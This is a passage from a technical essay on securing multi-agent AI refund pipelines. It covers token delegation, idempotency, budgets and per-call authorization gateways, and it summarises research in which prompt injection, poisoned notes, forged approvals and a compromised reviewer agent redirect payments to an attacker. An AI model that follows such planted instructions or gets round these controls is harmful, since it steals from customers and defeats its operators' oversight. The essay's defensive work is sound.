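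McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability, which the firm says it fixed within hours. The firm's investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data.

Edward Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) offers the most useful criticism of the vendor's account. He considers the flaw credible and probably serious, but objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what an intruder could reach, what its agent accessed and what the agent copied out.

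| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Lilli had a vulnerability | CodeWall and McKinsey agree |
| The agent retrieved live production data | CodeWall's account, which mentions a real employee identifier |
| An intruder could reach 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files | CodeWall's figures; Kiledjian notes that they might be row counts, with no published proof |
| An intruder could overwrite Lilli's system prompts | CodeWall's account; it does not claim to have changed one |
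| Consultants would receive altered advice, or the AI would leak confidential data | CodeWall's inference about what an attacker could do next |

McKinsey's denial is compatible with much of this, because it covers client data and doesn't mention employee records or prompts. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour timeline. He says CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" is too absolute, because a database can log changes and a company can keep earlier versions of its prompts.

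Whether CodeWall had permission is also disputed. It relied on McKinsey's public policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but Kiledjian found no confirmation that the policy covered Lilli's production systems. CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, told The Stack that his company considered the policy explicit authorization, and that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post. CodeWall was looking for customers at the time, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as a calling card.

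SQL injection is decades old, and exploiting this flaw didn't require fooling a model, but the possible effect is newer. If someone changed the review agent's stored instructions to accept any account named in a ticket, every later session would load the change, whereas a poisoned note affects a session only if a search retrieves it. Kiledjian recommends version control, integrity checks and monitoring for prompts. Narrower database permissions would also help, because software that saves search queries doesn't need to edit system prompts.

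### Approved at 09:00, paid at 15:00

Even if the instructions and notes are intact, the facts can change while a job waits. Suppose the review agent approves an $80 refund to `acct_CUSTOMER_17` at 09:00, but the payments worker doesn't reach the case until 15:00. In the meantime, the customer may have closed the account or recovered the money through their bank, or a thief with the customer's password may have changed the account on record to `acct_ATTACKER`.

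A time-of-check to time-of-use gap occurs when data changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Li and colleagues mention this among the failures that can happen without an attacker, since long-running tasks and recovery software may apply results to a system that has since changed. An agent can create the same gap within a single session if it reads a record, works on something else for an hour and then acts on the old text in its context.

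Fetching the latest record before paying keeps the worker from using the destination from 09:00, which may be a closed account by 15:00. But the destination on record at 15:00 may be an account that nobody reviewed. A check that the destination matches the account on record would approve the thief's change, because the record already contains it.

The approval therefore has to cover specific values. It could state the order, the amount and the destination, and expire after an hour. At 15:00 the payments API would find that the approval had expired and send the case back for review. If the worker arrived sooner, the API would compare the approved destination with the current account on record and check that nobody had already refunded the order. It should make these comparisons and record the payment in a single database transaction, so that no other change can slip in between. (The worker's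 credential can also go out of date while the job waits.)

The same delay creates a different problem when the reviewer is a person. Nguyen and colleagues warn about systems that carry out a request automatically if nobody answers in time. If the limit is two hours, an attacker could submit a refund request on Friday evening and it would go through before anyone returned on Monday. They recommend rejecting unanswered requests instead. This will delay some honest refunds, but staff can easily approve those later.

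### The same refund paid twice

After a timeout, the payments worker can't tell whether its request failed or only the reply got lost. If it never retries, some customers won't get their money, but if it does, others will get it twice. An idempotency key solves this. The caller attaches this unique label to a request, and the service carries out requests with the same label only once.

| Time | Event | Without a key | With the key `refund-case-5521` |
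|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | The worker calls `issue_refund` for $80 | The API pays $80 | The API pays $80 and saves the key with the receipt |
| 15:00:02 | The connection drops before the reply arrives | $80 paid | $80 paid |
| 15:00:30 | The call times out and the worker repeats it | The API pays another $80 | The API finds the key and returns the saved receipt |
| Result | | $160 paid | $80 paid |

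The API must save the key and the payment together. If it paid first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would make the payment again. The API should also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount or destination, and keep each key for longer than any job might wait before retrying.

After a timeout, an ordinary program repeats exactly the same request, but a model may write a new tool call, perhaps with a differently worded reason. If the model or the harness makes a new key for each call, the API will treat the second call as a new refund. The orchestrator should create the key when the review agent approves the refund, save it in the case file before the first attempt, and attach it to every call for that refund. It shouldn't use the order number alone as the key, because a customer may be entitled to separate refunds for two items in one order.

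An idempotency key has no effect on fraud. A single refund to `acct_ATTACKER` with a new key looks like any other first request.

### Runaway loops and budgets

An agent can also repeat work that never succeeds. Suppose the review agent rejects a case because the photograph is missing. The orchestrator returns the case to the research agent, which cannot get a photograph and submits the same finding again. Each agent is doing its job, but without a limit they could repeat this exchange for hours. Li and colleagues warn that attackers can also exhaust a system's resources on purpose. Natanzi and Tang call attacks that run up a victim's bill "denial-of-wallet".

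The cost of a session can grow faster than the number of steps because the model rereads its context at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a session of n steps processes 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. That is about 2.6 million tokens for 50 steps and 250 million for 500, nearly 100 times as many. Compaction slows this growth, and providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but a long session remains expensive.

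The harness can stop a loop by enforcing budgets. A refund case might get 40 steps, 30 minutes and $2 of model use. Each limit catches different failures. A few calls to a very slow service can use up the time in hardly any steps, while an agent that keeps opening huge attachments may reach the $2 limit first. Payouts need a separate limit in the payments API, because a hijacked agent can issue a large refund in one step that costs little in model use.

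These budgets have to apply to the whole case and cover every agent working on it. If each restart reset a 40-step budget, an orchestrator that restarted a failing session ten times would allow 440 steps over eleven runs. When a case reaches its limit, the harness should save the case's state and queue it for staff. It should also record whether a refund request is still unanswered, so that whoever picks up the case checks with the payments API before sending another $80.

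## Whose authority does a worker carry when it calls a service?

Agents can pass a spending limit along with a refund case, but in the pipeline as drawn, the authority to pay isn't tied to any case. The payments worker uses one API key for every refund, so the payments API can't verify which customer asked for the money or which agents handled the case.

### Three ways to give the worker authority

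A company could let the payments worker log in with a shared service account. It could instead use impersonation or delegation, in which the worker presents a token. A token is data, issued by an authorization server, that a caller shows a service as proof of identity or permission. Under impersonation the token names only the customer, while under delegation it names both the customer and the worker acting for them.

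*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a customer is indistinguishable from that customer within the rights the token covers, while an agent with delegated rights keeps its own identity.

| | Shared service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payments API can verify | The caller has the account's key | The caller has a token with certain rights of customer 17 | The payments worker is using certain rights of customer 17 |
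| What a thief gains from a copied credential | Refunds to any account until staff replace the key | Whatever the token allows for customer 17 until it expires | The same as with impersonation |
| What the log shows | The service account paid $80 | Customer 17 ordered an $80 payment | The payments worker paid $80 on behalf of customer 17 |

Delegation's advantage over impersonation is a more accurate log. Under impersonation, investigators looking into a wrong refund would find a record suggesting that the customer had made the payment. Delegation doesn't further limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, because the authorization server can restrict either kind of token to one order and a few minutes.

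Both arrangements need some adjustment for refunds, because customers can't normally order a company to pay them. The company has to define a narrower right, such as the right to claim back up to what the customer paid for their own order after the company has approved the claim. Service accounts still make sense for jobs that no customer requested, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with bank records.

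### Exchanging tokens at two handoffs

In a token exchange, a program sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for a new one to use at a particular service. Suppose customer 17 logs in and requests a refund on order 10482. The authorization server gives the orchestrator a case token that lets it read that order and refund at most $80 on it. Only the authorization server accepts the case token, so the orchestrator can't use it to call the payments API directly.

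The case token has to include both permissions from the start. A right to read an order can't shrink into a right to refund it, because the refund is a different action. Each handoff therefore passes on one part of the case token's authority:

| Field in the request | Handoff to the research agent | Handoff to the payments worker |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` (on whose behalf) | The case token for customer 17 | The case token for customer 17 |
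| `actor_token` (who will act) | The research agent's identity token | The payments worker's identity token |
| `audience` (where the new token will work) | `order-api` | `payments-api` |
| `scope` (what it will allow) | `read:order-10482` | `refund:order-10482:max-80-usd` |

The orchestrator's ordinary software sends both requests, without involving a model. The authorization server checks the tokens and applies the company's policy, which for the second handoff should include checking that the case has been approved. It then returns a new token. For the payments worker, the decoded token might look like this:

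```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "payments-api",
  "sub": "customer-17",
  "scope": "refund:order-10482:max-80-usd",
  "exp": 1791385500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-worker",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, and `exp` is the expiry time, here 15:05 UTC on October 7, 2026. The `sub` field names the customer. The outer `act` field names the current actor, the payments worker, and the inner `act` field names the orchestrator, which held the authority before the worker.

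Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a call must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, which are listed in the nested `act` fields, are "informational only". The payments API therefore can't enforce a rule such as "the review agent must have handled this case" by looking for the review agent in those fields. The authorization server has to check the approval before it issues the refund token. Investigators can still use the nested names to see how the authority reached the worker.

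The standard leaves several other safeguards to the company:

- **Meaning of the scope.** Each service defines its own scope strings. The text `max-80-usd` limits nothing unless the payments API understands and enforces it.
- **Narrowing.** A program can ask for less authority, but the standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The company's policy has to refuse requests for more.
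- **The old token.** An exchange normally leaves the original token valid. The orchestrator should pass on only the new token, because a hijacked research agent with the case token could try to exchange it for a refund token.
- **Who may ask.** If the authorization server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

Tying the refund to a logged-in customer stops one version of the altered refund. The thief who found an order number on a discarded parcel label can't log in as customer 17, so the authorization server won't issue a case token for that order. If the company also accepts claims by email, it needs another way to verify who sent them.

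### Proving which worker is calling

Delegation is only useful if another program can't pose as the payments worker. A workload identity identifies a running program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used set of open specifications for workload identities, gives each program a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/payments-worker`.

The worker can prove this name with a short-lived credential, so it doesn't need a permanent password. When the worker starts, a separate component collects evidence about it, such as where it is running and which software the company deployed there. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues a credential that ties the worker's name to a cryptographic key. The component replaces the credential before it expires.

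In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) recommend treating agents as workloads and giving them this kind of identity. They call static API keys, such as the one the payments worker started with, an "antipattern" for agent identity. These keys don't identify the caller, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

They also require companies to keep credentials away from the language model. In the refund pipeline, the harness would attach the token after the model wrote the tool call, so an injected instruction couldn't make the model reveal it. This won't help if the agent can read the credential from a file, as the PocketOS agent did when it found the Railway token.

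Short lifetimes make stolen tokens less useful. A five-minute token copied at a random moment will work for another two and a half minutes on average, and one found in last week's logs will have expired. But a program can do a lot in two and a half minutes. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds.

Binding a token to a key offers stronger protection. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it. A key-bound token contains a fingerprint of a cryptographic key, and the worker has to prove with each connection or request that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

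A worker commonly provides this proof in one of two ways. In mutual TLS, it proves possession of the key while setting up an encrypted connection. This works well for direct connections, but a proxy or gateway often ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the API. The worker can instead sign each request, for example with DPoP. Kasselman and colleagues warn that thieves can copy and resend signed messages too, so the signature should cover details such as the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number.

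Neither method protects against someone who controls the worker. In a test by Dantuluri and Sundi, a stolen key-bound token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal anything, because the agent's own harness will attach the token and provide the proof.

### When the customer has logged out

Suppose the customer files the claim at 09:00 and closes the browser, and the payments worker reaches the case at 15:00. A five-minute token issued that morning has expired, and the customer isn't there to approve another. A token valid all day would solve this, but anyone who stole it could use it until it expired.

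OAuth, the family of standards that includes token exchange, has refresh tokens for such cases. A program presents a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Jones and colleagues expect authorization servers to issue refresh tokens in an exchange mainly when the program needs access after the original credential has expired. But the company then has to store a long-lived secret for each waiting case, and the theft of one could be as serious as the theft of an all-day token.

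In the refund pipeline, the company controls both the authorization server and the payments API, so it doesn't need to store tokens in the queue. The queue could hold only a case number, while the authorization server records what the customer requested and what the company approved. At 15:00, the worker proves its identity to the server, which issues a five-minute token if the case is still valid. The server needs good protection, because anyone who can change its records can create authority for any case.

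Giving a worker the right authority is harder when a job needs data held by another company. At a July 2026 meeting of an IETF working group on workload identity, one participant described an agent that needs a user's data when nobody can contact the user. He wanted to avoid giving each agent its own refresh token. Others suggested transaction tokens, short-lived tokens tied to a single operation, but these mostly work within one organization's systems. The group did not settle on a solution, and several people thought the problem belonged with the OAuth group.

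Withdrawing permission is also difficult. If the customer cancels the claim, the authorization server can refuse to issue more tokens, but token exchange has no general way to cancel those already issued. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending security notices between systems, and require recipients to stop using cached permissions once they learn of a cancellation. Short token lifetimes limit the damage if a notice gets lost.

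A company can also go back to the customer for approval before a sensitive step. Kasselman and colleagues describe a protocol that sends the user a push notification asking them to approve a request. They concede that supporting approvals in the middle of a task may require more work.

### Where the standards stand

Specifications for delegation exist, but companies still have to combine them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that these specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of tokens. Two products may both support the `act` field but fill it in differently.

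Kasselman and his coauthors, who work at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, wrote their draft to show how existing standards fit together, not to invent a new protocol. At the July meeting, most commenters supported the draft, but one opposed adopting it yet because he thought it confused definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. By September 9, 2026, the working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, so its contents may still change, and it may never become a standard.

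The same meeting considered a proposal for tracking authority at each handoff. The proposal addresses agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator that started them, which makes every request appear to come from the orchestrator. One participant questioned how agents could share a credential if each use required proof of holding a private key.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents and asked for comments.

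### Four attackers and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much of this protection agent frameworks provide. They considered four threats, which would look like this in the refund pipeline:

- **Confused deputy.** Planted text leads the payments worker to use its legitimate authority for a thief.
- **Token theft.** A thief copies the worker's token and uses it from another machine.
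- **Privilege escalation.** Planted text leads the research agent to call `issue_refund`, which its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** A thief controls the research agent and uses its account to open every customer's record.

They derived eight requirements from these threats.

| Requirement | What it means in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every token leads back to a grant by a person |
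| Narrowing | A handoff can remove permissions but never add any |
| Binding to a workload | A copied token fails on another machine |
| Short lifetimes | A token expires soon after the worker needs it |
| Key rotation | Software regularly replaces keys and secrets |
| Revocation | Cancelling the case token quickly cancels the tokens derived from it |
| Tamper-evident audit | Staff can trace every payment through the chain |
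| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software decides whether a call may go ahead |

They consider the last requirement the most important because a company that lets a model decide who gets access has no protection once someone hijacks the model.

LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 met none of the eight requirements by default and left agents open to all four threats. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two. They acknowledge that none of these frameworks is presented as an authorization system. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit.

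MCP did somewhat better. Its authorization specification of July 28, 2026 restricts each token to one server, so a stolen token doesn't work at any other. It also supports short-lived tokens and checks them outside the model. However, it doesn't narrow permissions when one agent hands work to another. The paper is inconsistent on some details, with one table giving MCP partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for audit, and another doing the reverse.

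A good specification also doesn't guarantee good deployments. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, which found that over 40% offered their tools without any authentication. The researchers tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between the agents and their tools. It issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks every call. It blocked their examples of all four threats and resisted 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but such tokens would almost never have a valid signature, so this test mainly rules out programming mistakes.

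They also simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. With a broad bearer token, a compromised agent could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions its task allowed, an average of 1.5. The size of this reduction depends on how narrow the researchers made the tasks, so a company whose tasks need broader permissions would see less benefit.

The broker can block a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside the delegated permissions.

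VotalAI employees wrote the paper, which describes how the company's product, LLM Shield, meets the same requirements. The tests measured the separate broker rather than the product, and outsiders can't repeat them with the same code because it hasn't been released. The tests also didn't include a live model. The framework findings are easier to check, because three of the systems have public code and the fourth has a public specification.

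### How "Bounded Agents" narrows authority

Muruaga gives a mathematical description of narrowing and adds limits on what agents can do in combination. A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of actions that are forbidden together (X). At each handoff, software combines the sender's scope with the permissions of the receiving role:

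S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent hands a task to another, the receiving agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both agents' scopes allow, and it is bound by every prohibition in either scope. For example, if the orchestrator may read and refund order 10482 and the research agent's role permits reading any order, the research agent can read order 10482 after the handoff, but it can't refund it or read other orders.

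The scheme also sets budgets for the whole chain, including limits on the number of handoffs, irreversible actions and computing cost. Another budget covers potential harm. The operator gives each resource a score from 0 to 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if the score fits within what remains of the budget. For the agent at position i in the chain, the reachable resources are:

BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(i) − β_consumed(i)}

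Here blast(r) is the resource's score, β_max is the agent's limit and β_consumed is the amount already used. An agent inherits the amount its sender has used, and its limit can't be higher than the sender's. Since neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow, BR(i) is always contained in BR(i − 1). A compromise further down the chain therefore can't reach more resources than one higher up, though it may reach just as many if the operator doesn't narrow the scope or budget.

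Before each call, a gateway outside the model makes six checks:

1. The caller has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action fits the scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and the current policy.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly these arguments.
5. The system can record the action.
6. The action fits the task that the user or company declared at the start.

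The rule on combinations could stop the research agent and the email worker from leaking customer data together. The gateway keeps one history for the whole case, so after the research agent read a customer's record, the gateway would block another agent from sending an external email. It would also block the legitimate email telling the customer about the refund. The company could exempt this pair of actions for refund cases, but that would make the leak possible again.

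Muruaga tested the scheme on prompt injection benchmarks without requiring the attack to fool a model first. In AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work, he inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call. In InjecAgent, a set of prepared cases, he checked whether the scheme would block the attacker's tool.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the scheme | Success with it |
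|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Changing or creating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 0% attack success rates depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. He wrote the lists for these benchmarks, and a company would have to write lists for its own tools without knowing the attacks in advance.

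The scheme also prevented some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions instead. In banking, the rate fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without them. The figures without approvals are closer to an unattended refund pipeline, although rules written for one narrow job might cause fewer refusals. The checks were fast, with 99% taking at most 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop-class machine.

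Muruaga also designed his own attacks on the scheme, which blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden result. The unblocked variant read data in one session and sent it out in a later one, where the gateway had no record of the read. The refund pipeline's research agent could enable such an attack by saving customer details in its notes.

### What a correct token still allows

A correctly delegated token still lets a hijacked agent do anything within the token's scope. Suppose customer 17 files an honest claim, but the research agent reads a poisoned note that lists `acct_ATTACKER` as the account for this carrier's refunds. The review agent approves the case. The payments worker receives a token for a refund of at most $80 on order 10482, valid for five minutes and bound to the worker's own key, and uses it to send the $80 to `acct_ATTACKER`.

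Every identity check passes because the right worker is acting on a real customer's case. The order and amount are also within the token's scope. Even so, delegation limits the possible loss to $80.

Muruaga's results show how common this gap can be. About 308 of the 510 direct-harm attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded despite his scheme, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. He leaves it to other tools to check the arguments of individual calls.

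The company could close part of the gap by including the refund's destination account in the case token. When the customer files the claim, ordinary software could copy `acct_CUSTOMER_17` from the customer database into the token, and the payments API could reject a refund to any other account. This works for values that the company knows before an agent reads untrusted text. The research agent could still write a false account number in its finding, because that requires no permission from the order API.

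## What can stop an unauthorized call after the model has been fooled?

A payments worker with a correct token could still send $80 to `acct_ATTACKER`, because nothing compared the destination with the account the customer may use. Ordinary software can make that comparison after the model writes the tool call and before the payments API acts on it. This check is called per-call authorization, and the frameworks in Mellafe Zuvic's audit leave it to the developer.

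The check works the same way whether the bad call came from an injected ticket, a poisoned note or an ordinary mistake. Mellafe Zuvic points out that it would also protect against a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone trained into the model before the company installed it, as long as the backdoor acts through a tool call.

### Deciding and enforcing

NIST divides access control into two jobs, though one program can do both. A policy decision point (PDP) evaluates a request against the applicable policies and decides whether to allow it. A policy enforcement point (PEP) enforces that decision when someone requests a protected resource. In the refund pipeline, the PEP would be code that every `issue_refund` call has to pass through. It would hold the call, send the details to the PDP and forward the call only if the PDP allows it.

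A language model is a poor choice for either job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that neither a prompt nor a model's training can serve as a policy enforcement point (PEP), although it considers training a useful first filter.

The policy also must not depend on anything the model can write. Suppose the research agent could add accounts to the list of approved destinations, perhaps to help customers who had changed banks. A ticket that gets the agent to recommend `acct_ATTACKER` could also get it to add that account to the list, and the theft would then pass the check. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no allowed value, spending limit or other part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. His rule also covers policies drafted before deployment, and it keeps the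 policy fixed throughout a conversation.

The approved account can depend on a model indirectly, which is easy to miss. This happens if software looks up the account using an order number that the intake agent extracted. A poisoned note could lead the agents to replace an honest customer's order number with the thief's. The software would then approve a refund to the thief, because the thief's account is the one on record for that order. The order number should instead come from a form that the logged-in customer filled in.

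Writing policies by hand is slow. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that converts teams' plain-language rules to Cedar, AWS's policy language. Surapani and colleagues warn that authorization becomes circular when the model that needs it also writes the policy, because a manipulated prompt could then grant new authority. This danger seems small if a developer converts the rules in advance, with no outside text in the context, and reads the result, but it is much larger if an agent writes its own permissions for each ticket.

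### ScopeGate and the two refunds

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, combines a PDP and a PEP and uses no language model. It checks each call in a fixed order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Every restricted argument must have a value from its allowed set.
3. For a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. If the tool requires an idempotency key, the session must contain one from a trusted source.
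5. ScopeGate denies any call that fails a check or causes an error.

Suppose the policy for this case allows only `acct_CUSTOMER_17` as a destination and sets the ceiling at $80.

| Check | $80 to `acct_CUSTOMER_17` | $80 to `acct_ATTACKER` |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy list `issue_refund`? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the destination in the allowed set? | Yes | No, so ScopeGate denies the call |
| Is the amount a number from 0 to 80? | Yes | Not reached |
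| Is there an idempotency key? | Yes, `refund-case-5521` | Not reached |
| Effect | The customer receives $80 | No money moves |

The ticket's wording has no influence on the result, because ScopeGate never reads the ticket.

The published examples use a fixed list containing one merchant account. A refund desk pays thousands of customers, and a single list of all their accounts would protect very little, since the thief may be a customer too. Software would have to build a separate list for each case. The idempotency check confirms only that a key exists, so the payments API still has to detect reused keys.

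The algorithm doesn't verify who is asking. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) shows why this can matter. Kodathala's gateway verifies a cryptographic signature on each user's message and then applies rules about tools and arguments. He tested it on nine scenarios from a study in which researchers attacked live agents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version with only the argument rules blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was entitled to do, so the arguments looked legitimate. Kodathala also wrote the reduced version, so the test compares parts of his design rather than rival products.

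### How ScopeGate performed

Mellafe Zuvic prepared 48 calls designed to bypass ScopeGate, and the current version allowed none of them. Some contained invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types, altered tool names or odd amounts, and others lacked idempotency keys.

The same tests found a flaw in an earlier prototype involving NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number comes out false, so a program that only rejects amounts above the ceiling lets NaN through. ScopeGate now accepts an amount only if it is finite and within the range, so it rejects NaN.

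He also had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed. Both models had attempted every fraudulent payout in the replica of a WhatsApp payment agent, and ScopeGate blocked each one.

These results cover only his own attacks, but they are more convincing than such small numbers would usually be, because clever wording can't influence the result of looking up an account in a list. The remaining risks are programming errors, like the NaN bug, and policies that allow the wrong things.

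The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a control that blocked 20% of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about 11% of the time.

Kodathala tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a gateway that allowed payments only to known recipients. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. By the benchmark's scoring, neither model had fallen for an attack without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced useful work without improving the security score. The refund pipeline would have the same problem with an honest customer who had closed their old account.

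A control can avoid some of these refusals by checking where a value came from. *AgentCap* (2026) lets policy authors mark the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and retrieved text as untrusted. The control can then allow a payment that the user requested but block one to a recipient planted in a document. This helps less with refund tickets, because legitimate requests and attacks arrive through the same form. The company would need a separate place, behind a login, where customers can change their account.

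### A compromised reviewer in a four-agent pipeline

ScopeGate's tests cover single calls. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) traces an attack through a pipeline much like the refund example. A fixed program called the Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information. A Validator then approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database of email records. The Researcher and Validator both use a Gemma 4 model.

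The experiment had 60 tasks, of which 36 were safe and 24 unsafe. The researchers repeated it with three random seeds, which gave 180 trials for each main condition. They measured two things on the unsafe tasks:

- The unsafe action rate is the number of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out, divided by the number of unsafe tasks.
- The judgment bypass rate is the number of attacked unsafe tasks for which the Validator's real review didn't happen or failed, divided by the number of attacked unsafe tasks.

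The second measure can be high while the first is zero, if something stops the action after the reviewer has approved it.

The defense required the Executor to check for a signed, single-use token tied to the task. The Executor also looked up the action in a separate policy, through a component the researchers call a policy oracle.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
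|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned shared state | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned shared state | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

When the shared state was poisoned, the checks stopped every unsafe action even though the reviewer was still bypassed in every trial. The researchers built that bypass into the test by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged an approval without calling a model. The experiment therefore shows what the Executor does once an attacker controls the reviewer, and the 100% bypass rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker can fool one.

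The main policy also copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the trials, so its perfect score shows that the software enforced its list, but not that a correct list is easy to write. The researchers repeated the test with a list of permitted actions and resources that they wrote by hand without using the labels, and the software again blocked every unsafe action. But the same group wrote both the tasks and this second policy, which agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company writing rules for unfamiliar tickets should expect its rules to be wrong in some cases.

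### A signature is not permission

The researchers then tested the two checks separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The token check alone gave the same results as no defense, while the policy check alone blocked every unsafe action. They ran this comparison with only one random seed, but the result hardly depends on chance, because someone with the key can produce a valid signature for any action.

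Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". In the refund pipeline, a valid signature on an approval would prove that it came from someone with the review agent's key, but the payments worker would still need a rule about which account may receive the money. Signatures remain useful against attackers without the key, whom the experiment didn't test.

### When the attack blocks honest work

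The forged approval in a document never caused an unsafe action, even with the checks off, so those trials are no evidence that the checks work. Instead, the Validator treated the forgery as a warning sign and rejected about half of the safe tasks. The small difference between 59.3% and 49.1% doesn't show a benefit either, because the Executor's checks can only block more tasks. The researchers attribute it to variation in the Validator's judgment. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt refunds might exploit these rejections, since a clumsy forgery could get honest customers rejected.

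Adding an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator cut the share of safe tasks wrongly blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Observer is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove claims that someone has already approved the task. It can't approve or block anything itself.

With the Observer on, the Validator wrongly approved three of the 72 attacked unsafe tasks (4.2%). The Executor stopped all three. These cases are few, but they may be the most relevant in the experiment because a working model made the mistake and the policy prevented the harm. The Observer's success is harder to generalize because the planted approvals were conspicuous, and the researchers caution that a more plausible forgery could be harder to detect.

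### Rules that someone can write down

A fixed check needs a policy that someone can state in advance, such as the allowed destination and maximum amount of a refund. No list of argument values captures an instruction to be generous with loyal customers, so a fixed check can't enforce it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a larger test of enforced policies. It simulated a worst case in which agents directly carried out the attacker's instructions. Across 735 cases, up to 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model. None succeeded with policies, but the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks. The paper's claim that the policies miss nothing covers only actions the policy forbids, not actions it wrongly permits.

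A benchmark score can miss harm that a policy permits. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced the measured attack success rate to zero for two models, from 46.5% and 44.1%. But injected instructions still diverted some payments to recipients the user had paid before. The policy allowed those payments, so the score didn't count them.

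Similarly, in the refund pipeline, a customer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken can ask for $80 to `acct_CUSTOMER_17` and pass every check in ScopeGate. A refund to an honest customer who wanted a replacement can also pass. The rules limit the amount and destination of the money, but the agents still decide whether the customer deserves a refund.

### Many small payments

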